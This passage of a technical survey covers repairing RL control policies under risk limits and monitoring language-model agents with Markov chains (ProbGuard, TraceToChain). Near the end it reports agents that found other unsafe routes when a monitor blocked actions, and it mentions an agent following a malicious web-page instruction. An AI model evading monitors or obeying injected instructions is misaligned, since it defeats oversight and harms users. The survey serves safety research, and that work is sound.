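| Probability of pushing on | Collision risk | Average steps per run | Goals per 1,000 steps |
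|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.094 | 1.72 | 527 |
| 1/2 | 0.058 | 2.12 | 445 |
| 5/12 | 0.050 | 2.20 | 432 |
| 0 | 0 | 2.75 | 364 |

Meeting the limit of 0.05 makes runs 4% longer, and removing the risk altogether makes them 30% longer. The last column assumes that a new run starts as soon as the old one ends. This column is a useful check because a collision also ends a run, so the average length alone makes a dangerous robot look faster than it is.

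### The best performance within a risk limit

*Multi-objective model checking* looks for a policy that does well on several properties at once. PRISM's *Multi-objective properties* gives the syntax. For the robot, the query is:

`multi(R{"time"}min=?[ C ], P<=0.05 [ F "collision" ])`

This query returns the lowest average number of steps among all policies with a collision risk of at most 0.05. The reward "time" is 1 per step until the run ends, and `C` adds it up over the run. If the engineer limits both quantities, PRISM only determines whether some policy meets both limits. If neither has a limit, PRISM approximates the *Pareto curve*, the set of combinations in which one quantity can improve only if the other gets worse.

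One way to answer such a query is to solve a linear program whose variables are averages per run. For the robot, let *f* be the number of steps taken from "free", *p* the number of times it pushes on and *b* the number of times it backs off. Every visit to a state has to come from somewhere, which gives two equations:

*f* = 1 + 0.2*f* + 0.8*b*

*p* + *b* = 0.3*f* + 0.2(*p* + *b*)

The collision risk is 0.2*p*, and the average run length is *f* + *p* + *b*. With the risk limited to 0.05, the shortest average run is 2.2 steps, with *p* = 0.25, *b* = 0.35 and *f* = 1.6. The policy pushes on in 0.25/0.6 = 5/12 of its visits to "near obstacle", the same *q* as before. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008) reduces a much wider class of requirements to linear programs of this kind.

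The exact repair of the robot's policy therefore adds no unnecessary steps, but other repairs can. For example, if the robot can also wait near the obstacle, a repair might make it push on with probability 5/14, back off with 7/14 and wait with 2/14. The risk is again 0.05, but the average run now takes 2.30 steps, 0.18 more than with the original policy. Of these extra steps, 0.08 are unavoidable at this risk limit, and a better repair would avoid the other 0.10.

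The comparison also depends on which policies the engineer can deploy. If the robot must always take the same action near the obstacle, it can meet the limit only by always backing off, and the best attainable average is 2.75 steps. In larger models, finding the best policy of this kind is much harder than solving the linear program.

Interval iteration narrows a lower and an upper bound around the answer, but PRISM does not support it for these queries. The engineer should therefore build the Markov chain for the resulting policy and check it again with a sound method. When the full MDP is too large for such a query, a repair method can try to limit the performance loss by keeping the repaired policy close to the original.

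### Learning from a safety controller

*Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) starts with a network already paired with a safety controller. At each step, a program simulates the network a few steps ahead. If the simulated run becomes unsafe, the safety controller searches for a safe continuation that begins with the network's action. If it finds none, it substitutes another action.

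This is slow. In a driving simulation, the network took 0.0003 seconds to choose an action and the safety controller took 0.39 seconds, although the car needed a new action every 0.03 seconds. Frequent switching also hurts performance. Zhou and colleagues prove a bound on this loss for runs of *H* steps that each cost between 0 and 1:

extra cost ≤ ε₁*H* + ε₂(*H* − 1) + ε₃*H*(*H* − 1)/2

Here ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ are the probabilities that the safety controller intervenes in at least one, two and three states of a run. The extra cost is at most ε₁*H*, because a run without interventions costs the same as before and any other run costs at most *H* more. The cost therefore can't grow with the square of the run length, although their bound does and they conclude that the cost can too. With *H* = 100 and all three probabilities at 0.1, ε₁*H* is 10, while their bound is 515.

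*Naive repair* trains the network on the safe runs until the safety controller no longer intervenes, but the network also learns the controller's clumsy driving. *Minimally deviating repair* continues from there by adjusting the safe runs so that their actions come as close as possible to the original network's without making any run unsafe, and then training on the adjusted runs.

In one test, a car had to reach a hilltop at a speed of at most 0.02. The original network took 83.8 steps on average but always arrived too fast. Naive repair raised the average to 89.3 steps, and minimally deviating repair to only 84.9, an increase of 1.3%. In the driving simulation, the car crossed a patch of ice on a roundabout and had to return to its lane within five seconds if it slid out:

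| Controller | Average speed (m/s) | Lowest speed (m/s) | Average distance from mid-lane (m) | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no ice | 8.0 | 7.1 | 0.27 | 396 |
| Original, ice | 8.0 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 420 |
| Original with safety controller, ice | 7.1 | 1.2 | 0.81 | 454 |
| Naive repair, ice | 7.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 440 |
| Minimally deviating repair, ice | 7.9 | 5.2 | 0.63 | 413 |

Zhou and colleagues then removed the ice. The naively repaired car steered inward where the ice had been and briefly crossed the inner lane boundary, while the other repaired car stayed in its lane.

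These are good results, but they come from test runs. In the hilltop test, the program accepted a network after a batch of 20 runs in which the safety controller never intervened. At 95% confidence, this shows only that fewer than 14% of runs need an intervention, so the engineer should keep the safety controller in place after the repair.

### Changing the scores in decision trees

In *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, Cascioli, Jain and colleagues repair policies made of about 20 decision trees. Each tree sorts the current state into one of its leaves, and each leaf holds a score for every action. The policy adds up each action's scores across the trees and takes the action with the highest total.

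The repair program searches for unsafe runs and finds the faults in them. It then changes the leaf scores as little as possible so that the policy no longer picks the faulty actions in those states. Suppose two trees give pushing on scores of 2 and 1, and give backing off 1.5 and 1. Pushing on has the higher total, 3 against 2.5, so a total change of slightly more than 0.5 reverses the decision. With many faults and actions, finding the smallest change becomes a mixed-integer linear program. If the trees can't distinguish two states that need different actions, the repair program adds a tree that can.

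Cascioli and colleagues tested this on 13 kinds of task. A starting state counts as unsafe if any run from it can fail. The table shows some of the results:

| Task | Unsafe starts, before and after | Runs that reach the goal, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 22.4%, 0% | 77.6%, 100% |
| Aircraft logistics, 4 jigs | 100%, 0% | 85.0%, 100% |
| Stacking 8 blocks, version CI | 1.1%, 0% | 92.0%, 77.7% |
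| Stacking 8 blocks, version CA | 1.3%, 0% | 91.8%, 37.3% |
| Truck on a two-way icy road | 100%, 0% | 17.2%, 13.8% |
| Truck on a one-way icy road | 100%, 100% | 88.2%, 90.9% |

They conclude that making the policies safe did not reduce performance except in block stacking, where the repaired policies got stuck in loops. The two-way icy road is a second exception. Repair without the verifier left 29.3% of starts unsafe, and 20.4% of runs reached the goal. Fixing the remaining faults removed the unsafe starts but lowered the share of runs that reached the goal to 13.8%.

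Of the 19 task versions with a reported result, the policy reached the goal more often after repair in nine, equally often in seven and less often in three. In three of those seven, the policy had never reached the goal before repair, so its success rate could not fall. In the car-following task, every run that missed the goal was unsafe, so preventing unsafe runs was bound to increase how often the policy reached the goal.

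The loss in version CI of block stacking was avoidable. The program had found only one fault there, and Cascioli and colleagues also tried adding a small tree that penalizes the faulty action only in the faulty state. This removed the unsafe starts too, and 92.8% of runs reached the goal. But such narrow fixes usually improved safety much less than changing the leaf scores, which corrects all states that share a leaf. On a large two-way road, 80.9% of starts were still unsafe after the narrow fixes, compared with 0.3% after changing the leaf scores.

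A decision counts as a fault here if it gives up guaranteed safety, however small the risk. Removing the four-state robot's only fault, pushing on, would leave it with an average of 2.75 steps, although meeting a probability limit of 0.05 requires only 2.20. Cascioli and colleagues suggest that, under a probability limit, a fault should be a decision that makes the limit unattainable. The leaf changes would work as before, but the researchers leave the harder problems of finding such faults and verifying the result to future work. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (2026) speeds up the search for faults of the existing kind. Its algorithm starts from a given policy and changes it only where it finds unsafe states.

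### Protecting what already works

Even a small change to a policy can cause failures where it was previously safe. *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires repairs to preserve existing safety. Its method, ISAR, divides the starting states into small regions and uses a verifier to prove which ones are safe. It then makes random changes to the network's weights to repair the failing regions one by one. It tests each change on 100 sampled starting states in each protected region and rejects the change if any of them fail. At the end, the verifier checks every region again.

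The tests used an underwater vehicle that must stay within a set distance of a pipe, and a car that must climb a hill within 110 steps. ISAR lost none of the verified regions and repaired 81.4% of the failing ones for the vehicle and 23.5% for the car. Minimally deviating repair, Zhou and colleagues' method, also lost no verified regions for the vehicle, but it lost about 90% of them for the car. The comparison puts this method at a disadvantage because the safe controller meant to supply its examples succeeded from only 2 of 8,173 failing starts, though it does show how much the method depends on good examples.

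Protecting verified regions lengthened the repair from 27 to 1,560 seconds for the vehicle and from 15 to 360 seconds for the car. Without this protection, the repair broke 9 verified regions for the vehicle and 29 for the car. These times exclude verification, which took an average of 6 minutes per region for the vehicle and 33 for the car. One full pass takes roughly 200 hours of processor time for the vehicle's 2,000 regions and 490 hours for the car's 900, although many processors can share the work.

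Mixing ordinary situations into the training data is a less demanding precaution. It limits the loss of performance but gives no guarantee about the size of that loss. *AeroRSI* (2026), which repairs a drone's navigation policy, adds states from successful flights and trains the network to keep its current action there. Otherwise, the drone learns behaviors from the repairs, such as frequent turns, and repeats them where nothing was wrong.

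### Repair compared with shielding

A *shield* checks the policy's actions at run time and replaces the unsafe ones, as Zhou and colleagues' safety controller does. It doesn't change the policy's weights, so it can't cause side effects in states where it never intervenes. But it adds computation to every decision, and the safe action it picks may not be the best one.

In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) measured how much computing time a shield adds for five networks that steer a particle around obstacles. None of the networks collided in 100 test runs, but a verifier found inputs for which each of them would act unsafely. A shield that was always on prevented all collisions and replaced only 5% to 11% of actions, but computing took 31 to 40 times as long as without it. Corsi and colleagues then used the verifier to prove in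 which regions each network is safe, and switched the shield off there. Computing then took 13 to 22 times as long as without a shield, after about two hours of verification per network. In a robot navigation task, the same method reduced the factor from about 4.5 to between 1.5 and 3.6, but there they relied on statistical estimates instead of proof.

A repaired network runs as fast as the original, so repair has the advantage over shielding when the same problem keeps coming back. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for obstacles that appear after deployment, recommending shields for those that soon disappear and repair for those that stay. Its method changes the policy only if necessary, and only in a box around the new obstacle, then proves that the combined system is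 safe. The average reward fell by 16.2%, though some of that loss is probably unavoidable, since a new obstacle can block the best route. The repair was 17.3 times faster than retraining, counting only the cases in which retraining worked.

Shields that depend on imperfect predictions can make a policy perform worse. Lu and colleagues tested a shield that made the underwater vehicle fail from 4.9% of the starts where it had previously succeeded. In the hill-climbing task, the shield intervened wrongly in 41.8% of previously successful starts.

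Shields that enforce a probability limit usually block every action whose risk exceeds a threshold. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes these risks with a model checker. On a slippery grid with lava, agents trained with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 quickly earned high rewards with few accidents, while an agent without a shield had accidents throughout training.

However, a threshold for single actions does not set a limit on the risk of a whole run. If the four-state robot pushes on once and then always backs off, its collision risk is 0.2. A threshold below 0.2 therefore always blocks pushing on. A higher one never blocks it and leaves the overall risk at 0.058, so no threshold produces the policy with a risk of 0.05.

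In *ProSh*, Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) give the agent a risk budget for the run and add the remaining budget to the state. They prove that this preserves the best attainable performance if the environment is deterministic. The shield estimates risk with a learned network, so the guarantee depends on that network's accuracy. *RECREG* (2026) also learns its shield, and trains a backup policy alongside the main one to supply the replacement actions.

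An engineer can compare repair and shielding by treating the network and its shield as one policy. The model checker then computes the risk and the average run length for that policy, as it does for a repaired network.

### What to report about a repair

A repair needs a limit on the loss as well as on the risk. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) builds both into its definition: a repair succeeds only if violations fall below a threshold and accuracy drops by no more than a stated tolerance. For the four-state robot, the basic figures would be:

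| Measure | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Collision risk from "free" | 0.058 | 0.050 |
| Collision risk from "near obstacle" | 0.154 | 0.133 |
| Average steps per run | 2.12 | 2.20 |
| Fewest average steps possible within the limit | | 2.20 |
| Share of decisions changed | | 2.3% |

The share of decisions changed should reflect how often the policy makes each decision. The robot comes near the obstacle an average of 0.6 times per run and acts differently in one visit out of 12, which is 0.05 changed decisions in 2.2 steps. A count of changed weights or grid cells doesn't measure this, because the policy may rarely use those weights or cells.

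The report should also list new violations, such as starting states from which the risk has risen, even if the overall risk has fallen. In *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (2026), language models tried to repair faulty networks, and two of the attempts made the network worse, so the study gives the share of harmless attempts as well as the share of successful ones.

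The computing time for a repair should include verification, data collection and failed attempts. In Lu and colleagues' tests of minimally deviating repair, training took less than a second, but generating the training examples took 40 to 50 minutes.

### When a repair is cheap

Most of the evidence that repair reduces performance only slightly comes from tasks in which some policy is completely safe, as was true of 12 of the 13 kinds of task that Cascioli and colleagues used. But the existence of a safe policy does not guarantee a small loss. Block stacking is one exception, and the four-state robot is another, since it needs 30% more steps to follow its safe policy. Repairs reduced performance least where a failure also kept the policy from reaching its goal or carried a large penalty, as in ReachECO's cruise control tests. VESPA's average return on CartPole fell by about 15%.

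The one-way icy road is the only kind of task in the set without a safe policy. The policy reached the goal slightly more often there after repair, but every starting state still counts as unsafe because at least one run from it can fail. The result doesn't show whether failures became less likely, so it can't support the claim that an unavoidable risk can be lowered with little loss of performance.

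Repairs can also be expected to lengthen runs more under strict risk limits. A policy that can choose at random can mix two other policies and achieve any combination of risk and run length between theirs. As a result, each further reduction in risk adds at least as many steps as the previous reduction of the same size. For the four-state robot, every 0.01 reduction in risk adds 0.11 steps. In a task with many decisions, the best policies first make the changes that add the fewest steps for a given reduction in risk, so a small performance loss under a loose limit is a poor guide to the loss near the lowest attainable risk.

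A direct test would use an MDP that is small enough for PRISM and has some unavoidable risk. Researchers could repair the same policy for several limits and measure how far each result lies from the Pareto curve.

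## Larger systems and language-model agents

Most of the models described so far have at most about a million states, or at most four continuous variables. Many real systems are far larger. A language-model agent, a program in which a language model chooses each step, has no predefined list of states.

### What stops the method from scaling

Ten variables with ten values each have ten billion combinations. Storing one 8-byte probability for each combination takes 80 gigabytes, even without the transitions, and an eleventh such variable multiplies this by ten.

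Adding agents has the same effect. In the 10 × 10 avoidance game, the agent and two obstacles can each be in any of 100 positions, which gives the 100³ = one million states that COOL-MC could still handle. A third obstacle would raise the number to 100 million. If several agents choose actions, each one also multiplies the number of joint actions.

If a policy has memory, each state of the chain must include what the policy remembers. If the policy uses its last three observations, and each can take 1,000 values, the chain may need a billion states.

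When a policy takes images as input, there are too many possible images to list, since even a black-and-white image of 10 × 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, or about 10³⁰. If a simulator draws exactly one image for each state, the program can show that image to the network and store only the underlying state in the chain. But a real camera takes many different images of the same scene, depending on light and dirt. The network's action in a given state is then partly random, and the engineer has to estimate how often the network picks each action.

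When the environment's rules are unknown, the engineer also needs data for every state that matters. Budde and colleagues calculated that estimating one probability to within 0.01 can take up to 9,701 samples. A model with a million states could therefore need almost ten billion recorded steps.

Marzari and colleagues describe two theoretical obstacles. One is that it is NP-hard to determine whether a network picks a forbidden action anywhere in a region of inputs, so no known algorithm can always do it in time polynomial in the network's size. This obstacle affects methods that analyze whole boxes of states, such as MOSAIC, but not COOL-MC, which runs the network on one state at a time.

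The requirement being checked can also enlarge the model. To check that a car stops within 100 steps of seeing a yellow light, the model checker has to combine every state with every value of a counter for the remaining steps, which can make the model about 100 times larger. For requirements in linear temporal logic, a language for describing whole runs, the combined model can be exponentially larger than the original. Marzari and colleagues conclude that this makes formal verification intractable for systems with many variables or long horizons.

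### Ordering platelets and maintaining bridges

A model can have far fewer states than its variables have combinations of values, as in Gross's 2026 study of platelet ordering. Platelets, which blood banks supply for transfusions, keep for only about five days. On each weekday the policy orders up to 30 units for the next morning. The state consists of the day of the week, the stock of each age, the pending order, and a marker that shows whether the order or the day's demand comes next. These variables have 12.4 billion combinations. But stock and orders together can't exceed 30 units, and Gross found that the full MDP has only 1.7 million states.

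A second study applied COOL-MC to the maintenance of three bridges. The state includes each bridge's condition on the ten-point scale that American inspectors use. Every year, the policy chooses no work, minor work, major work or replacement for each bridge, within a budget of 10 units every four years. With ten bridges, the conditions alone would have ten billion combinations.

| Task | States in the full MDP | States in the trained policy's chain | Risk under the trained policy | Lowest attainable risk |
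|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platelets | 1,684,220 | 5,209 | 2.9% chance of running out within 200 steps | about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Bridges | 156,579 | 27,856 | 3.55% chance that a bridge fails within 20 years | 0 |

Both studies used a computer with 16 GB of memory, and building and checking the bridge chain took 51 seconds. Exact checking is therefore practical for management problems of this size. But Storm also solved both full MDPs and found far safer policies than reinforcement learning did. The optimal platelet policy minimizes only the risk of running out, so it may waste more platelets. Even so, an engineer with a model this small could start from an optimal policy. Checking a trained network matters more when the full MDP is too large to solve.

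The platelet result also depends heavily on how its label defines running out. In Gross's model, the day's demand and the delivery of the pending order happen in the same step, so the stock can be zero afterwards only if the policy ordered nothing that day. If patients need 20 units on a Wednesday and the blood bank has 12, the model doesn't count this as running out if a delivery is due the next morning. The 2.9% leaves out many of the shortages that could harm patients. It also covers only 100 days, because each day takes two steps.

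Gross used the *until* operator to find out how much warning the blood bank would get. The probability that the stock stays at 5 units or more until it drops to zero is 1.5%. So in about half of the counted cases of running out, the blood bank would have no period of low stock in which someone could step in.

In the bridge study, Gross invented most of the deterioration rates, so the 3.55% is not an estimate for real bridges. The more useful finding is that the policy had learned to do less maintenance near the end of training, because training ended at year 20 and later failures were not penalized. When Gross changed the policy's input so that it always acted as if it were in the last four years, the probability of failure rose to 7.5%.

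Gross also found that the policy uses up its budget with a probability of only about one in a million, and concluded that it spends cautiously. The low probability may instead result from COOL-MC's substitution rule, which here replaces any action that costs too much with doing nothing. The policy's most common choice costs 4 units a year, but the budget is only 10 units per four years. After two such choices, the budget could stay at 2 units and never reach zero while the bridges decay. Counting the substituted actions would show whether this happens.

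These findings suggest repairs, such as training over a longer period. Gross proposes a cycle of training, checking, explaining and refining, but does not carry out the refinement.

### A language model as the policy

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* extends COOL-MC by letting a language model take the place of the trained network. For each state, the program writes a prompt that describes the task and the current values and asks which action to take, then converts the reply into an action. The rest of the procedure stays the same.

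The study, from October 2025, tested five small open models on three tasks. A taxi must not run out of fuel, a trader must not go bankrupt, and a walker must cross a frozen lake with four holes, where only a third of the steps go in the intended direction. The table gives the probability of each failure:

| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Walker falls into the water | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
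| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n, E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral, 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Network trained by reinforcement learning | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

Mistral's score on the lake looks excellent, but its chain has only four states and ten transitions. A walker that always tries to go up from the top left corner produces exactly this chain, because it can only slide along the top row. It never falls in or reaches the goal. Checking an *until* property that required the walker to reach the goal would have exposed this.

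These scores don't show how well current models would do, since those are far more capable. The limits of the method matter more than the scores. Llama needed about one second per state on the trading task, so a chain with a million states would take more than 11 days. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, took over four hours for the 17 states of the lake.

The study also fixed the random seed, so the same prompt always gave the same reply. A deployed model usually picks its words partly at random, and another seed could give a different policy with a different risk. To account for this randomness, the engineer would need the probability of each action in each state, as in Gross and Spieker's method for random policies, but the study's interface did not provide the models' word probabilities.

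Each prompt contained only the current state. This makes the language model memoryless, as the method requires, but a typical agent also receives instructions, its earlier steps and tool results.

### Checking the text itself

History is no longer a problem if the state is the complete text so far, because a language model computes the probabilities for the next word from this text. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, build a Markov chain from such states. Each transition adds one *token*, a word or part of a word, with a probability taken directly from the language model.

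A language model has tens of thousands of possible tokens at every step, so the program keeps only the most likely ones, adding them until their total probability reaches a threshold α or their number reaches a limit *k*. All other tokens lead to a single end state, which the program does not explore. The program repeats this for a fixed number of steps, then scores each text, for example by counting male and female words. Storm can then compute the probability of a given score.

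In one test, several models continued the words "The player won because" by five tokens, with α = 0.8 and *k* = 15. For Mistral-7B, the chain had up to 260,351 states and took more than 13 hours to build and check. The probability that the text had more male than female words was 3.65%, compared with 0.30% for more female than male words. In another test, the models continued the opening words of the novel *Lolita* by five tokens. The probability that the text closely matched the original was 33% for Gemma-7B and 6% for the smaller Gemma-2B.

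These numbers are lower bounds, because the unexplored end state may contain more texts of the same kind. If every step keeps just 80% of the probability, five steps keep 0.8⁵, or 33%. The true probability of a male-leaning text could then be anywhere from 3.65% to about 70%. Gross and colleagues report some evidence of this effect for Gemma-2B and two tokens, where raising *k* from 9 to 32,000 increased the result from 0.4% to 0.5% and the number of states from 499 to 9,637.

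This approach can't cover an agent's whole run. Even if each step has only two likely tokens, there are about 10³⁰ different texts of 100 tokens, and an agent may write thousands of tokens. To keep 99% of the probability over 1,000 tokens, every step would have to keep 99.999%. The method is better suited to short, critical outputs, such as a yes-or-no decision or the name of a tool.

### Estimating a chain from an agent's runs

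An engineer can cover long runs by recording what an agent does and sorting its steps into a few abstract states. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) does this to predict unsafe behavior while the agent runs.

An expert first chooses *predicates*, statements that are either true or false at each step. In the main example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on. The predicates are "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the time limit has passed". Three predicates give at most eight abstract states, and the expert rules out impossible states and transitions. The unsafe state is the one in which the stove is on, the agent is not in the kitchen and the time limit has passed.

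The program then counts the moves between states in the recorded runs. When the stove was off and the agent was in the kitchen, the next step turned the stove on in 31 of 184 cases, so this transition has a probability of 16.85%. To avoid treating an unseen move as impossible, ProbGuard adds 1 to the count of every move that the expert allows:

*P*(*s*, *s*′) = (*n*(*s*, *s*′) + 1) / (*n*(*s*) + *k*)

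Here *n*(*s*, *s*′) is the number of recorded moves from *s* to *s*′, *n*(*s*) is the total number of moves from *s*, and *k* is the number of allowed next states. The correction changes little when *s* has been visited many times. For example, if *n*(*s*, *s*′) is 31, *n*(*s*) is 184 and *k* is 3, the result is 32/187, or 17.1%. But after only 20 visits, a move that never happened gets a probability of 1/23, or 4%. If that move leads to the unsafe state, the correction alone can make a safe agent appear unsafe.

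While the agent runs, ProbGuard finds the agent's current abstract state and looks up the probability that it will stay safe. If the probability is below a threshold θ, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. For example, if the agent is about to leave the kitchen with a 0.86 probability of staying safe and the threshold is 0.9, ProbGuard adds a warning that names the rule and the predicted risk.

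### How much data the guarantee needs

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues give a *probably approximately correct*, or PAC, guarantee for this chain. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the computed probability differs from the true one by at most ε. It applies once the number of visits *n* to every state satisfies

*n* ≥ (1.1*B*)² · (2/ε²) · ln(2/δ′) · [1/4 − (*m* − 2ε/3)²]

Here δ′ is δ divided by the number of states, and *m* is the largest distance between 1/2 and any of the estimated probabilities of moving from that state to another. *B* measures how strongly small errors in the transitions can affect the final result. For eight states, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and *B* = 1, about 350 visits to each state are always enough. If *B* is 10, the number of visits is 100 times larger.

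For the household tasks, *B* ranged from 1 to 481, and the researchers calculate that the guarantee requires between 530 and 100,000 runs. The upper figure seems too low, because with *B* = 481 the formula requires at least 15 million visits to each state. For 100,000 runs to be enough, each run would have to pass through every state about 150 times.

They also tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a self-driving system that does not use a language model. The car stays in the same abstract state for long periods, and *B* was between 10 million and 100 million, so they used the plain counts and a weaker guarantee, which requires 185 to 1,016 runs. PRISM's formula for estimating a single probability by simulation also gives 185 for these values of ε and δ. A guarantee for one probability has limited use here because the monitor relies on a different probability in every state.

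Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used only 30 runs per task in their experiments. They acknowledge that this is too few for the guarantee, but they wanted to see whether the monitor is useful anyway. With 30 runs, the standard margin of error for a simple proportion can reach ±0.18 at 95% confidence. The guarantee also doesn't cover errors from badly chosen predicates.

### What the monitor achieved

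The household agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in simulated tasks. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues counted how often it behaved unsafely and how often it completed its task:

| Response to a predicted risk | θ | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
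| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Add a warning to the prompt | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The warnings balanced safety and task completion much better than stopping the agent did. For every 100 tasks, they prevented about 27 unsafe outcomes and reduced the number of completed tasks by 12. Stopping the agent at the same threshold prevented 38 unsafe outcomes but reduced the number of completed tasks by 49, so the monitor must have stopped many runs that would have ended well.

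The threshold does not limit the overall risk. At θ = 0.9, the monitor steps in whenever the predicted risk is above 10%, but 14.1% of the runs with warnings were still unsafe. One reason may be that the chain describes the agent without warnings. The researchers collected all the runs beforehand and did not update the chain, although a warning is meant to change what the agent does next.

In the driving tests, the monitor predicted every violation, up to 38.66 seconds ahead. At the threshold that gave the 38.66-second warning, it also raised an alarm in every safe test run. At θ = 0.3, it raised no false alarms, but its longest warning was 15.84 seconds, and in one scenario the warning came only 0.01 seconds before the violation.

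Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behavior in language-model agents. They consider monitoring the most mature enforcement method, but they note that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. In one study they describe, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents that carry out transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. A Markov chain estimated before the monitor was added would not have predicted this.

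### Testing whether the chain fits an agent

ProbGuard depends on an expert to choose the predicates. TriCEGAR, another tool from 2026, instead derives its abstraction from the recorded runs, as does TraceToChain, the tool in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*. TraceToChain describes each step by features such as the type of tool used, whether the step is a retry, and any error code. It then groups similar steps automatically, counts the moves between groups, and adds two final states for success and failure.

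TraceToChain also tests whether the chain fits the runs. One test asks whether the previous state matters once the current one is known. It fits a second chain, in which each move depends on the last two states, and compares the two with the *Akaike information criterion* (AIC), which rewards a good fit but penalizes extra parameters:

ΔAIC = −2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2(*k*₂ − *k*₁)

Here ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the log-probabilities of the recorded moves under the two chains, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the chains' numbers of free parameters. TraceToChain accepts the simpler chain if ΔAIC is positive. With five groups and two final states, each row has six free parameters, so the simpler chain has 30 parameters in 5 rows and the other has 150 in 25 rows. TraceToChain therefore rejects the simpler chain only if the longer memory raises the log-probability by more than 120.

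The other test compares how many steps the successful runs took with how many the chain predicts. It uses the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test*, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A chain has to pass both tests because comparing run lengths can miss a dependence on earlier states. In the study, on 15 sets of artificial runs in which the next state depended on the last two, the run-length test never detected the problem, but the AIC rejected the simple chain every time. On 30 sets from a true Markov chain, both tests accepted the simple chain.

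The tests have gaps that matter for safety. The comparison of run lengths uses only successful runs, so a chain can pass even if it mispredicts when failures happen. The AIC test covers only one extra step of history, so it could easily miss a long delay between cause and effect, such as when an agent reads a malicious instruction on a web page at step 3 and follows it at step 20.

The study also tested predictions on new runs. It used Markov chains to generate 400 runs for each of seven imitation agents, fitted a new chain to half of each agent's runs, and compared that chain's predictions with the other half. For every number of steps up to 50, the predicted and observed shares of successful runs differed by at most 0.053. Because the runs came from Markov chains, this result shows that TraceToChain can recover such a chain from noisy data, but not that real agents behave like one. The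 study acknowledges this limitation and leaves tests on real agents for future work.

### Why agents are harder than robots

An agent's next step can depend on anything in its context, whereas a robot's may depend on only a few measurements. Suppose the household agent is in the kitchen with the stove on. It leaves with probability 0.8 if a user has just asked it to fetch a package, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. If half of the cases include such a request, the chain, which merges the two situations, gives 0.45 for both. The monitor then underestimates the danger after a request, when it is greatest. Merging unlike states usually causes this kind of error, but for an agent, there is no obvious limit to the number of details that could matter.

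The expert can add a predicate for the request, but each new predicate can double the number of states. Twenty predicates allow about a million states, and 30 runs would visit only a tiny fraction of them.

Predicates can also leave out the hazard. In the kitchen model, an agent that leaves a towel on a hot burner and stays in the room counts as safe. A robot's designer can often list the main ways it can cause harm, such as collisions and falls. This is much harder for an agent that can write code, send messages and spend money. Having a language model write the formal requirements does not yet solve this problem. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of language models' translations into a planning language had the right meaning.

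The probabilities can change when the engineer switches to another model, rewrites the prompt or gives the agent new tasks. Even with a fixed agent, one chain may average over very different tasks. If an agent always succeeds at half of its tasks and always fails at the rest, its success rate is 50%. A chain with this success rate predicts that two attempts at the same task both succeed 25% of the time, but the true figure is 50%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* suggests looking for such a gap as a warning sign. Attackers are a harder case, because they can make a rare transition common by choosing inputs that make the agent fail.

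### Whether anyone has closed the loop

None of these four studies of language models checks an agent, repairs it and then checks it again with a new chain. The two that use Storm, by Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, stop after the check. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* shows how to calculate the effect of a small change, such as adding a backup for a tool that fails, and recommends a new test run if the effect looks large, but it does not make such a change to a real agent.

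Wang, Poskitt and colleagues come closest to verifying and repairing a language-model agent with probabilistic model checking. Their warnings changed the agent's behavior, and they measured the unsafe rate again afterwards. But the warnings work like a shield and leave the agent itself unchanged, and the new rate comes from counting outcomes rather than from a Markov chain built from the monitored runs.

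An engineer could try to repair the agent by changing the prompt or retraining the model, then record new runs, test whether the abstraction still fits, and compute the risk again. If each round needed the 530 runs that ProbGuard calculates for its easiest household task, it would take more than 17 times as many runs as the researchers recorded.

For some hazards, the engineer can repair the agent's surroundings instead of predicting its behavior. Suppose the stove switches itself off whenever the agent leaves the kitchen. The engineer can model the stove and the room as an MDP in which the agent may take any available action at any time, and compute the highest probability of an unattended stove under any policy. If the switch works reliably, this probability is 0. The result holds for every language model and every prompt, because the maximum covers all policies, including those that remember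 their whole history. But it requires a model of everything the agent's tools can do to the stove. The restriction must also be strict enough. If the agent had free control of the stove, it could leave it on every time, and the maximum would be 1.
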